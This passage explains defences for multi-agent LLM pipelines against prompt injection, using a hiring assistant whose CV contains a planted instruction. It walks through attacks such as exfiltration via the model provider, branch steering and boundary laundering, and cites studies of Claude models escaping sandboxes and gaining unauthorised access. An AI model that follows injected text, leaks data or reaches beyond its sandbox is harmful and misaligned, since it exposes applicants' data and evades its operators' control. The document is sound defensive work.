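permitted passages = what the user may read ∩ what the agent may read ∩ what the task needs

The symbol ∩ means that a passage must be in all three sets. To apply the rule, the retrieval system stores each document's access list with its passages. For each search, the system discards every passage outside the permitted set, ranks the rest by relevance, and sends the highest-ranked ones to the model.

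The system should check permissions before it ranks passages. Suppose it takes the ten best passages first and then removes the eight that the recruiter isn't allowed to read. The recruiter gets a poor answer based on the remaining two, though ten readable passages may have been available further down the ranking. The recruiter might also infer from the short result that hidden documents match the query. Asking the model to leave out the forbidden passages is worse, because the private text is already in its input, where an injected instruction can get the model to reveal it.

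Access lists in the index also go out of date. If a recruiter moves to another team on Monday and the index updates its lists on Friday, the recruiter can still search the old team's CVs until then. The pipeline can prevent this by checking the current permissions of the few passages it is about to send to the model, which adds a short delay.

The rule limits how many other people's records an attack can reach. It does not remove the false applicant's CV, which the recruiter is authorized to read, just as the privileged user in OMNI-LEAK was authorized to read the private table.

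### How Agyn combines the layers

Agyn is an open-source platform for running agents inside a company, and it combines several of these layers in one documented design. Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe how it starts an agent:

1. A user sends a message in a conversation thread. Each thread has its own instance of the agent, tied to that user and task.
2. The platform collects the secrets the agent's tools need, requests a network identity for the agent, and creates a pod, which is a group of containers that run together.
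3. The agent runs in the main container. Each MCP server runs in its own container beside it, with separate files and processes.
4. The platform puts each secret only into the container that needs it, typically a tool server's, and never into the container that drives the language model.
5. If the agent is idle for five minutes, the platform stops the pod and deletes its network identity.

Agyn uses OpenZiti, an overlay (a private network that runs on top of the ordinary one), for traffic to the platform's services. Agents identify themselves through mutual TLS before any application code runs. Access rules then let each agent connect only to the services it needs. A gateway passes the agent's identity along, so later services can also identify which agent made the request. Another permission system controls which users may configure or talk to which agents.

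In the hiring assistant, the document agent's pod would hold two containers, one for the agent and one for the CV search tool and its key. The Slack key would be in the notification agent's pod, so an attacker who took over the document agent would not find it there.

The design has a few weaknesses. Containers in a pod share a loopback interface, which carries network traffic within a machine, so a compromised tool server could try to connect to the others in its pod. Each server should therefore verify the source of every request. The agent's working files also remain after the pod stops, so that the agent can continue the thread when the next message arrives. Any injected text in those files would remain too, though only in that thread.

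Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. They support this with their own feature comparison against four other platforms, and they report no attacks on Agyn. They also say that connection rules, spending caps and the coverage of the permission system still need work. The separation of containers and secrets is worth copying, but the evidence does not fully support the conclusion.

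### The hiring assistant's blast radius

We can see how much these layers achieve by counting what a hijacked document agent can reach. The hiring assistant has four data stores: the CVs, the applicant database, the shortlist file and the long-term memory. It has five tools, which search CVs, query the database, edit the shortlist, send email and send Slack messages. Suppose the company holds records on 12,000 applicants, and the recruiter handles 240 of them.

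Before segmentation, all four agents run in one program with the same passwords and an open internet connection. Afterwards, each agent has its own container and tool keys, and the retrieval system and database apply the recruiter's rights. The agents can directly reach only one outside address, the model provider's. The first tool policy from the previous section also applies, so the notification agent can message only Julie.

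| What the attacker can reach | Before | After | After, if the orchestrator also follows the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stores | 4 | 2 (CVs, shortlist) | 4 |
| Tools | 5 | 2 (search CVs, edit shortlist) | 4 (all but email) |
| Outbound destinations | Any internet address | 1 (model provider) | 2 (model provider, Julie on Slack) |
| Applicants' records | 12,000 | 240 | 240 |

The last column is a fairer measure for a pipeline than the middle one, which looks very good and which a supplier would probably quote. The orchestrator reads the document agent's replies, and experiments show that orchestrators often act on such text. By that measure, the attacker can still affect every data store and use four of the five tools.

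The bottom two rows show the lasting gains. The attacker can reach 2% of the records and can send them to two destinations instead of anywhere on the internet. These gains come from the network limits, the tool policy and the access rights. Separate containers make it possible to apply different limits to different agents, but a company that used them and left the network open would gain much less.

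A count like this doesn't reflect how much the danger varies between destinations. A message to Julie is less dangerous than one to a stranger, though it becomes more dangerous if Julie's own AI assistant reads it.

### How attacks cross the boundaries

The false applicant controls neither of the two remaining destinations, but data can still leave through an approved one. Li and colleagues point to an agent's connection to its model provider, which is encrypted, always permitted and carries a lot of text, so stolen records hardly stand out. To collect them, the attacker could include the key to their own account with the same provider in the injected text, so that the agent uploads the records there. A proxy that replaces the key on every outgoing request with the company's own should prevent this, because the records would arrive in the company's account.

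Other approved services forward requests. Ghosh's example is the public package proxy for the Go programming language, which fetches material from other sites on request. An agent could hide data in the address it requests, and the proxy would deliver that data to the outside site.

Agents that are separated on the network can still pass information to each other through shared files. Li and colleagues describe one agent leaving sensitive data in a shared folder and another picking it up and sending it through its own model connection. Neither agent's behaviour looks suspicious on its own. The hiring assistant's shortlist file works the same way. The document agent has no connection to tomorrow's session, but it can write a sentence into the file today that the orchestrator will read tomorrow. Letting the agent write to the file only through a tool that accepts nothing but candidates' numbers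 would remove most of this channel, but it would also remove the notes that recruiters may want beside each name.

The false applicant's instruction can also pass from the document agent to the orchestrator, because the link between them has to stay open. Both agents have valid certificates, and the connection is on the approved list. Ghosh acknowledges that Tracekit Box controls "who the agent may talk to, not what it says". A network boundary checks addresses and, in some designs, the format of a request, but not the meaning of the text.

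The actual boundary may also differ from the one the designer intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A company should therefore test its boundaries from inside each container by trying to reach a forbidden site, look up an outside domain name, call the cloud credential service and open another agent's files. It should repeat the test whenever the configuration changes.

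### What stronger models change

Segmentation has always relied partly on the effort an attacker needs to move between zones. An attacker in one zone has to find a flaw or an exposed password to get into the next, and people with the skill to do that are scarce and expensive to hire. Recent models make this work much cheaper.

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had stronger security controls than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both from OpenAI, compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew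 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The models were told to break in, whereas a hijacked agent has a different job and usually fewer tools. Still, a designer should no longer rely on a boundary just because getting through it would be tedious. It makes more sense to remove unneeded software, connections and credentials from each zone, so that an attacker has less to find, and to monitor for attempts to cross between zones.

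Agents sometimes leave their sandboxes even when no attacker is involved. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Anthropic's models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

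These scenarios deliberately tempted the models, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would do this in ordinary work. They do suggest that a forgotten password within an agent's reach is a risk even when nobody has planted an instruction to use it. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. But these measures depend on the model's cooperation, which an attacker's text may undermine.

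## Keeping untrusted text from steering an agent's plan

Network rules cannot evaluate the content of messages between agents, and tool policies cannot distinguish permitted calls prompted by the recruiter from those prompted by an applicant. Another approach is to keep applicants' text away from the model that chooses the actions. The hidden line in the false applicant's CV may then change the content of a planned message, but it cannot add a message to the plan. This property is called control-flow integrity.

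The main designs protect a single agent, so assume for now that one agent holds all the hiring assistant's tools.

### Two models instead of one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an assistant that receives a stranger's email telling it to delete all its user's mail. Willison proposed splitting such an assistant into two models. The planning model receives the user's request, decides what to do and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.

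The planning model must not read the quarantined model's answers either, because an injected instruction could survive in them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how the planning model can use those answers without reading them. Ordinary software stores each answer under a name, such as $summary. The planning model outputs a request to send $summary to Julie, and the software inserts the text only when it makes the tool call.

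This keeps untrusted text from changing which tools run, but not the values they receive. Suppose the plan is to find an address in a document and send a file there. A line injected into the document can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the file will be sent to it. Willison later welcomed the CaMeL system partly because it addresses a flaw in the original pattern.

### One request in CaMeL

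Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, at Google DeepMind in 2025. It keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Suppose the recruiter asks for a summary of candidates 131 and 212 to go to Julie on Slack, and candidate 212 is the false applicant. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the parts of CaMeL that would handle this:

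1. The planning model reads the request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When a line of the program requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which returns a value such as a name or a summary.
4. The interpreter attaches capability tags to each value. They record its sources and its permitted readers.
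5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy is a Python function that examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

A simplified program for this request would be:

```
cv_1    = read_cv(131)
cv_2    = read_cv(212)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these candidates", cv_1, cv_2)
send_slack_message(recipient="Julie", message=summary)
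```

The planning model finishes writing the program before the interpreter opens either CV. The quarantined model reads the hidden line when the program's third line runs, and the hidden line can make it write anything into the summary. The hidden line cannot make the agent send an email, because the quarantined model has no tools and the program contains no email call.

### How tags combine, and a send they block

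When the interpreter computes a value z from two others, x and y, it combines their tags:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The new value inherits both sets of sources, and only people who may read both originals may read it. If the company lets each applicant read their own CV, the tags in the example are:

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| cv_1 | Applicant 131 | Recruiter, Julie, applicant 131 |
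| cv_2 | Applicant 212 | Recruiter, Julie, applicant 212 |
| summary | Applicants 131 and 212 | Recruiter, Julie |

Suppose the company's policy for every messaging tool requires the recipient to be one of the message's readers. Julie is one of them, so the Slack message goes out.

The recruiter then asks the assistant to email candidate 212 about how the two applications compare:

```
cv_1    = read_cv(131)
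cv_2    = read_cv(212)
address = quarantined_model("Find the email address", cv_2)
note    = quarantined_model("Compare these applications", cv_1, cv_2)
send_email(recipient=address, body=note)
```

This program does contain an email call, and the hidden line can make the quarantined model copy candidate 131's phone number into the note. But the note's readers are

{recruiter, Julie, applicant 131} ∩ {recruiter, Julie, applicant 212} = {recruiter, Julie}.

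Applicant 212 is not among them, so the interpreter blocks the call. It would also block the call if the CV made the quarantined model return some other outside address. It would allow a note based only on cv_2, because applicant 212 may read that CV. The tags enforce the rule that a candidate's address may receive only that candidate's details.

The policy is not based on the note's wording, so it would block an innocent comparison too. It also depends on accurate tags, so someone has to decide who may read a CV and make sure every tool labels its output accordingly.

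### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first, so it can respond to some of what it learns as it works.

FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. The labels combine much as CaMeL's tags do. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. The conversation that the planning model sees also has labels.

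If a tool returns data that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model still sees the rest of the tool's output. For a job application, it might see the submission date, which the company's own server recorded, but only a name such as #cv_212 in place of the CV. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL and FIDES both aim to keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

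The planning model can open a variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label. Two policies limit what can happen next:

- A consequential tool call may run only if it is trusted, meaning that no untrusted text influenced it.
- A call that sends data out may run only if everyone who will receive the data may read it.

If the planning model opens the false applicant's CV and then tries to send an email, the first policy blocks the email, whatever the CV contains. A company can loosen this policy to allow an untrusted message body as long as the recipient and the decision to send came from trusted text.

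The planning model can learn something from a CV more safely by asking the quarantined model a question and restricting the form of the answer. If the recruiter wants to invite only candidates who can start in January, a yes or no is enough, and that single bit is too small to contain an instruction. A choice among four options carries two bits. FIDES can include the answer's type in its label, so that a policy accepts a yes or no from an untrusted source but rejects a sentence.

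| What the hidden text tries to do | How CaMeL stops it | How FIDES stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Add an email to the plan | The planning model never reads the text, so the program has no such call | The text stays in a variable; if the planning model opens it, the integrity policy blocks the email |
| Put candidate 131's details in a planned email to candidate 212 | The policy compares the recipient with the readers | The confidentiality policy makes the same comparison |
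| Send a planned email to a different address | The policy refuses an address that is not a reader's | The integrity policy refuses an untrusted address |
| Exaggerate candidate 212's experience | It does not | It does not |

CaMeL stops the first of these attacks earlier than FIDES does and relies less on well-written policies. FIDES gives the planning model more freedom, so its policies have to catch the model's bad decisions.

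### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. With no policies in force, an ordinary agent let through 152 attacks and FIDES let through 21, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With policies, neither let any through. An ordinary agent with labels and policies is therefore just as secure on this test. Hiding data in variables matters because it lets the agent finish more of its work, as the share of tasks completed without an attack shows:

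| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES did worse on travel because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

A better model does not help with tasks that CaMeL's policies forbid. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL with newer models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, many of which the policies forbid. With GPT-5.2, it completed 67% of tasks with the policies off and 37.5% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 71% and 37.5%. The test had only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

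With the policies on, no attack succeeded in any finished run. With them off, attacks succeeded in one of 240 finished runs on GPT-5.2 and four of 382 on MiMo-v2.5. Despite these low rates, companies have reason to keep the policies on, because a plan fixed in advance can already contain the tool calls an attacker needs. Garby and colleagues found that this was possible in 47 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack. The hiring assistant's request to email candidates is the same kind of case. In the other 97 pairings, the attack needed a call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, and fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all of these attacks.

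Even the first group had an exception, a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. An attacker was therefore able to choose what the agent ran by supplying the file's contents.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 tasks and blocked 26. The remaining 22 failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted. A stronger planning model might fix these failures.

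The two designs also differ in how many tokens they use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted both to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because FIDES resends the full history to the planning model at every step. The gap should be smaller for an agent with ordinary tools, since CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo average about 5 tool calls, compared with 41 for computer use.

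### Simpler patterns for narrower jobs

Many companies do not need a general-purpose assistant, and a narrower one can use a simpler design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns. The last two entries in the first column of the table below are the Dual LLM pattern and the programming approach that CaMeL uses.

| Pattern | How it works | A task it suits | What injected text can still do |
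|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A help desk that resends confirmations | Nothing through the results, though a hostile user can pick a wrong action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Sending today's interview schedule to Julie | Change the message's contents |
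| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives an answer in a fixed form; another step combines the answers | Ranking CVs | Change the answer about its own document |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | A public chatbot whose users may be hostile | Distort the query made from the prompt |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted values only by name | Filling in a summary template | Change the values |
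| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Email and calendar work with several steps | Change the values |

One case study is a résumé-screening assistant. In the naive version, a single model reads all the résumés together, so one applicant can add a hidden line telling the model to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. In the map-reduce version, a separate, isolated model reads each résumé and fills in a form with fields such as years of experience and highest degree. Ordinary software then ranks the forms. A dishonest applicant can still exaggerate their own experience but can no longer lower another applicant's ranking by tampering with that applicant's record.

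Summaries are harder to secure because free text can carry an instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the planning model write a template, such as "Candidate X has Y more years of experience than the others", and that software fill in the blanks. A recruiter would find such summaries stiff, and fixed fields will miss whatever is unusual about a candidate.

Their case study of a SQL agent involves a similar trade-off. If no model reads the rows a query returns, text in the database cannot influence a model. But the agent then cannot notice that the rows fail to answer the question and try a better query.

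They advise companies to build agents for specific applications and to combine patterns. The hiring assistant could use map-reduce for ranking and plan-then-execute for messages, which would handle much of a recruiter's work without CaMeL's interpreter. The company would still need a rule about who may receive what.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call. A plan may therefore process hundreds of CVs, incurring the cost of all the model calls, and then fail on its last line. CaMeL's policies also apply to one call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about order, such as requiring the recruiter to approve the shortlist before any invitation goes out.

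CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks the whole program first:

1. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every step between them. An "if" becomes a fork, and a loop becomes a choice between going round again and leaving.
2. It marks each point with the tool called there and with whether each argument came from a trusted source.
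3. A model checker, which is software that tests a rule against every path through the map, looks for a path that breaks one of the company's rules.
4. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of that path and rewrites the program. This repeats until the program passes or reaches a limit on repairs.
5. CaMeL runs the accepted program with its usual checks.

The rules use temporal logic, which can express "always", "eventually" and "until". The shortlist rule would be

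A[ ¬send_invitation U approve_shortlist ],

which means that on every path, the program sends no invitation until it has obtained approval, and that it does eventually obtain it. Another rule could require that whenever the agent cancels an interview, it later notifies the candidate:

AG( cancel_interview ⇒ AF notify_candidate ).

No check on a single call could enforce that, because the violation is a call that never happens.

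Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce 28 CaMeL security policies in CaMeLoT and fully succeeded with 22. The other six depend on facts known only while the program runs, such as who has access to a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check them. In a scenario about handling security alerts, CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. CaMeLoT was bound to do better in this comparison because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to express.

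Because CaMeLoT checks plans early, it treats a value as untrusted whenever it cannot determine in advance whether the value is trusted. It therefore sometimes rejects a safe plan. In the comparison on 97 tasks, CaMeL completed seven that CaMeLoT did not pass.

The planning model has not read any CVs when it writes the program, so CaMeLoT mostly catches careless mistakes in plans rather than hijacked plans. For example, a plan might take a recipient's address from a CV, and it is better to find that mistake before the CV arrives.

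### What the guarantee omits

Peters-Gill and colleagues define an agent as having control-flow integrity when it is confined to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. But if a recruiter pastes a paragraph from a CV into the request, the planning model treats that paragraph as the recruiter's own words. Even when the request contains no untrusted text, the definition covers less than it may seem to.

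The hidden line in applicant 212's CV can make the quarantined model report a false value, such as ten years of experience instead of two. The tag will correctly name applicant 212 as the source, but the false number will still appear in the summary. The applicant could have done the same by lying openly. Reading two CVs in one call is worse, because the line can then also make the model describe applicant 131 unfavorably. A separate call for each CV prevents this.

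In **branch steering**, untrusted data determines which branch of a program runs. Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to invite everyone with five years of experience and reject the rest. The program contains both actions, and each applicant's CV determines which one runs without adding anything to the plan.

Foerster and colleagues named this attack and showed it on agents that use a browser. A browsing plan usually includes a branch for dismissing cookie notices. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. Tool policies are little help with clicks, so the researchers tried two other defenses, but attacks got past both. One compared the screen with the page's underlying code, and the other had a second model confirm what the first had seen.

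Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, measured the problem on a new benchmark of 101 tasks. In the cases ordinary agents could attempt, isolating the planning model made little difference: attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a Dual LLM agent without data policies.

The proposed remedy, COBRA, sets each branch's permissions before the agent sees any untrusted content. For instance, the branch that dismisses a cookie notice may contact only certain sites, and the branch that pays a bill may use only a certain account. Proxies, including a modified version of ceLLMate's, then check the web requests and tool calls that the agent's actions produce. When the agent moves to a new branch, the old branch's permissions end. COBRA reduced the attack success rate to 0% and kept 97% of the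 Dual LLM agent's utility.

The attackers in these tests knew how COBRA worked but could not see the plan or adapt to it. COBRA also cannot detect false claims in a CV. If the plan permits either an invitation or a rejection for candidate 212, and the CV is the only evidence, the candidate can still get an invitation by lying about their experience. Someone has to check that experience against another source.

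**Side channels.** An observer can sometimes infer a secret from what the agent does. If the agent messages Julie only when a candidate's salary demand exceeds the budget, anyone who notices the message can infer that the demand is over budget. FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover these leaks, or leaks through timing and network packet size. Costa and colleagues judge that blocking every indirect flow would restrict the agent too much for it to be useful.

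Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tags miss some leaks of this kind. A program based on their example shows how:

```
over = True
tmp  = True
if salary > limit:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    over = False
if over:
    send_email("someone@example.com", "Over budget")
```

If the salary is above the limit, the interpreter sets tmp to False and tags it as private. It then skips the line that would change "over", so "over" still counts as public. The email goes out, even though the value of "over" reveals whether the salary is above the limit.

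An applicant cannot write this program, so the leak requires a strange or compromised plan. CaMeL's loop for retrying after an error is another weakness, since it runs outside the interpreter that tracks the tags. Each attempt can reveal whether a policy blocked it, and repeated attempts can leak a secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents that tracks these flows, and proved its central guarantee in the proof checker Lean. The guarantee does not cover information leaked by whether a program finishes.

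The plan includes a summary for Julie, and the hidden line can put a fraudulent link in it or an instruction aimed at Julie's own AI assistant. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with replies to the user treated as harmless, though they note that a company could apply policies to those as well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an email can also carry stolen data in invisible characters, so a person who approves the message may see nothing wrong.

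### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contain. Sending Julie a summary is data-independent, but handling the requests in this morning's emails from candidates is not, because one candidate may want a different interview time and another may want to withdraw.

A planning model that cannot read the emails cannot determine which tools to use. If it does read them, every candidate gains some influence over that choice. An attacker can steer an agent through the same information the agent needs to adapt, so better engineering can reduce the utility lost by withholding that information but cannot eliminate the loss. Costa and colleagues count 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks in AgentDojo as data-dependent, compared with 44% of the banking tasks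 and 43% of the Slack tasks. The high share in banking helps explain why policies reduce utility so much there.

Planning for many possibilities can recover some of these tasks. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write about 40 branches per computer-use task, and roughly half of the branches never ran. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected agent completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. Plans written in advance also need precise tool descriptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that an ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format from the output itself, whereas CaMeL's planning model needs the format before it writes the program.

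Another way is to let the plan mark a particular untrusted value as trusted, which is called endorsement. Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in their language, allows this. The planning model writes the endorsement into the program before the agent reads the data, and anyone auditing the program can see it. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks always on. Without endorsement, the completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% on Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% on MiMo-v2.5.

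Across the three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs with endorsement. In both, the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No label can resolve that case, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file.

For the candidates' emails, a short list of fixed labels would be safer than endorsing free text. The quarantined model could classify each email as "reschedule", "withdraw" or "other", and the assistant could leave everything under "other" to the recruiter. A hostile email could still move or cancel an interview, but only the sender's own if ordinary software looks up the candidate's number from the verified sender's address.

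## Keeping data marked as untrusted when it passes between agents

The hiring assistant divides its tools among four agents. The company could protect each agent with CaMeL, but a sub-agent treats the orchestrator's messages as its user's request, and those messages contain text from applicants.

### Three protected agents, one successful attack

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a pipeline of three CaMeL agents to test this. An orchestrator directed a SQL agent, which could query a database of job applicants, and a notification agent, which could send email and Slack messages. GPT-5.2 was both the planning model and the quarantined model in every agent. The researchers asked the pipeline to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the applicants. They had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' data to an outside address, ruth@email.com.

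The orchestrator's planning model wrote a program much like this:

```
raw_info = sql_agent("Retrieve the complete job applicant information.")
summary  = quarantined_model("Summarise this", raw_info)
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie via Slack: " + summary)
```

The attack then went through in four steps:

1. The SQL agent ran its one planned query. Its planning model never saw the result.
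2. The orchestrator received the result as a variable and had the quarantined model summarise it. The planted instruction survived in the summary.
3. The program's last line joined the summary to the instruction for the notification agent.
4. The notification agent's planning model read the whole string as its user's request and wrote a program that sent Julie the Slack message and emailed the data to the outside address.

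The SQL agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs as they did without the planted text. The notification agent also followed its plan, but the attacker had helped write it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, meaning that untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when one agent passes it to another.

They ran the agents without any security policies. In the hiring assistant, the tool policy that lets the notification agent message only Julie would have blocked the email. The attacker could still have influenced what the agent did within that limit. CaMeL's own policies about who may read a value would have helped less, because the summary loses its tags once it becomes part of a request.

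Protecting agents one at a time does stop some attacks. In OMNI-LEAK, text in an open table gets a SQL agent to read a private one. This requires a query that the user's request did not call for, and a CaMeL agent cannot add one to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried the attack five times with CaMeL on every agent, and it never succeeded. The system still answered the harmless questions. Five trials are weak evidence compared with the 3,000 that Naik and colleagues ran on each model, so the argument about the plan is the better evidence. That argument does not cover the attack on Julie's summary, which needed no extra query because the summary already contained the data.

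### Why the guarantee does not carry over

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2026) describes security in multi-agent systems as non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove a specific version of this for pipelines in which agents call sub-agents as tools. Even if every agent has control-flow integrity on its own, a pipeline with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data will have some user request that makes its overall plan depend on untrusted data.

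The proof needs two assumptions about how flexible the agents are:

- For every agent and each of its tools, some request makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
- For any two of an agent's tools, some request makes the agent call one with any given arguments, and then call the other with arguments that depend on the result. A sub-agent counts as a tool, and the two tools may be the same.

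If the agent that has the untrusted tool also has a sub-agent, under the second assumption some request will make the agent call the tool and then build the sub-agent's instruction from the result, so the sub-agent's plan depends on untrusted data.

If the agent has no sub-agent, it must have a parent. By the first assumption, some instruction makes the agent return the tool's result to its parent. By the second assumption, some request makes the parent give the agent that instruction and then call it again with a new instruction built from its reply. In that second call, the agent's own plan depends on untrusted data.

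The hiring assistant's SQL agent, for example, has a parent but no sub-agent. Suppose the recruiter asks which cities the applicants live in and how many vacancies the company has in each. The orchestrator gets the city names from the SQL agent and puts them into its next instruction to the same agent. Applicants typed those names into a form, so if one of them typed a command instead, that command reaches the SQL agent's planning model.

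The theorem shows only that such a request exists, not that an attacker can exploit every request. It also counts even harmless dependence on tool data as a failure. Still, the assumptions are realistic for agents that take instructions in ordinary language. A designer can break the second assumption by restricting the orchestrator to a fixed list of instructions, though this makes the system less flexible.

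### A message channel and a data channel

Multi-CaMeL, the remedy that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, splits each call to a sub-agent in two. The last line of the orchestrator's program would become:

```
notification_agent(
    message   = "Send the text in 'summary' to Julie via Slack.",
    variables = {"summary": summary}
)
```

The notification agent's planning model sees the message but not the contents of the variable. It could write this program:

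```
text = get_variable("summary")
send_slack_message(recipient="Julie", message=text)
```

The planted instruction may still appear in Julie's Slack message, but it cannot add an email.

The orchestrator's planning model has instructions to put anything that came from a tool in the variables, but the design does not depend on the model following them. The interpreter rejects any call whose message depends on tool output, even harmless output such as a date from the company's own calendar, so it would reject the original version of the call. It also keeps the capability tags on values passed as variables, so the notification agent's interpreter can still check which applicants the summary came from and who may read it. The company can therefore apply a policy across the whole pipeline by enforcing it at each agent.

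Under the message rule, each sub-agent's plan depends only on trusted text. Replacing every call to a sub-agent with that sub-agent's plan gives one large plan for the pipeline that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Branch steering is still possible, because a CV can determine which of the orchestrator's fixed instructions the notification agent receives.

The rules depend on the interpreter tracking the tags correctly. Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter and inherits the flaw that Garby and colleagues found, in which a value can keep a trusted tag even though an untrusted condition determined it, and such a value could end up in the message. Multi-CaMeL avoids the leak through CaMeL's retry loop because it does not retry failed runs.

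### Attacks on MultiAgentDojo

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned AgentDojo into a multi-agent benchmark called MultiAgentDojo. They divided the tools in each of its four areas among two to four sub-agents and added an orchestrator. The office tools, for example, went to an email agent, a calendar agent and a drive agent. Splitting the tools did not make the tasks noticeably harder. Without attacks or defences, average utility was 71.7%, compared with 71.0% for a single agent.

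Pairing each of the 97 user tasks with every attack goal in the same area gives 949 cases. The researchers ran all of them on five models in three configurations, with these attack success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
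| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from protecting each agent individually. Nine of 4,745 attempted attacks (0.2%) still succeeded, five on GPT-4.1 and four on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all nine were cases of boundary laundering.

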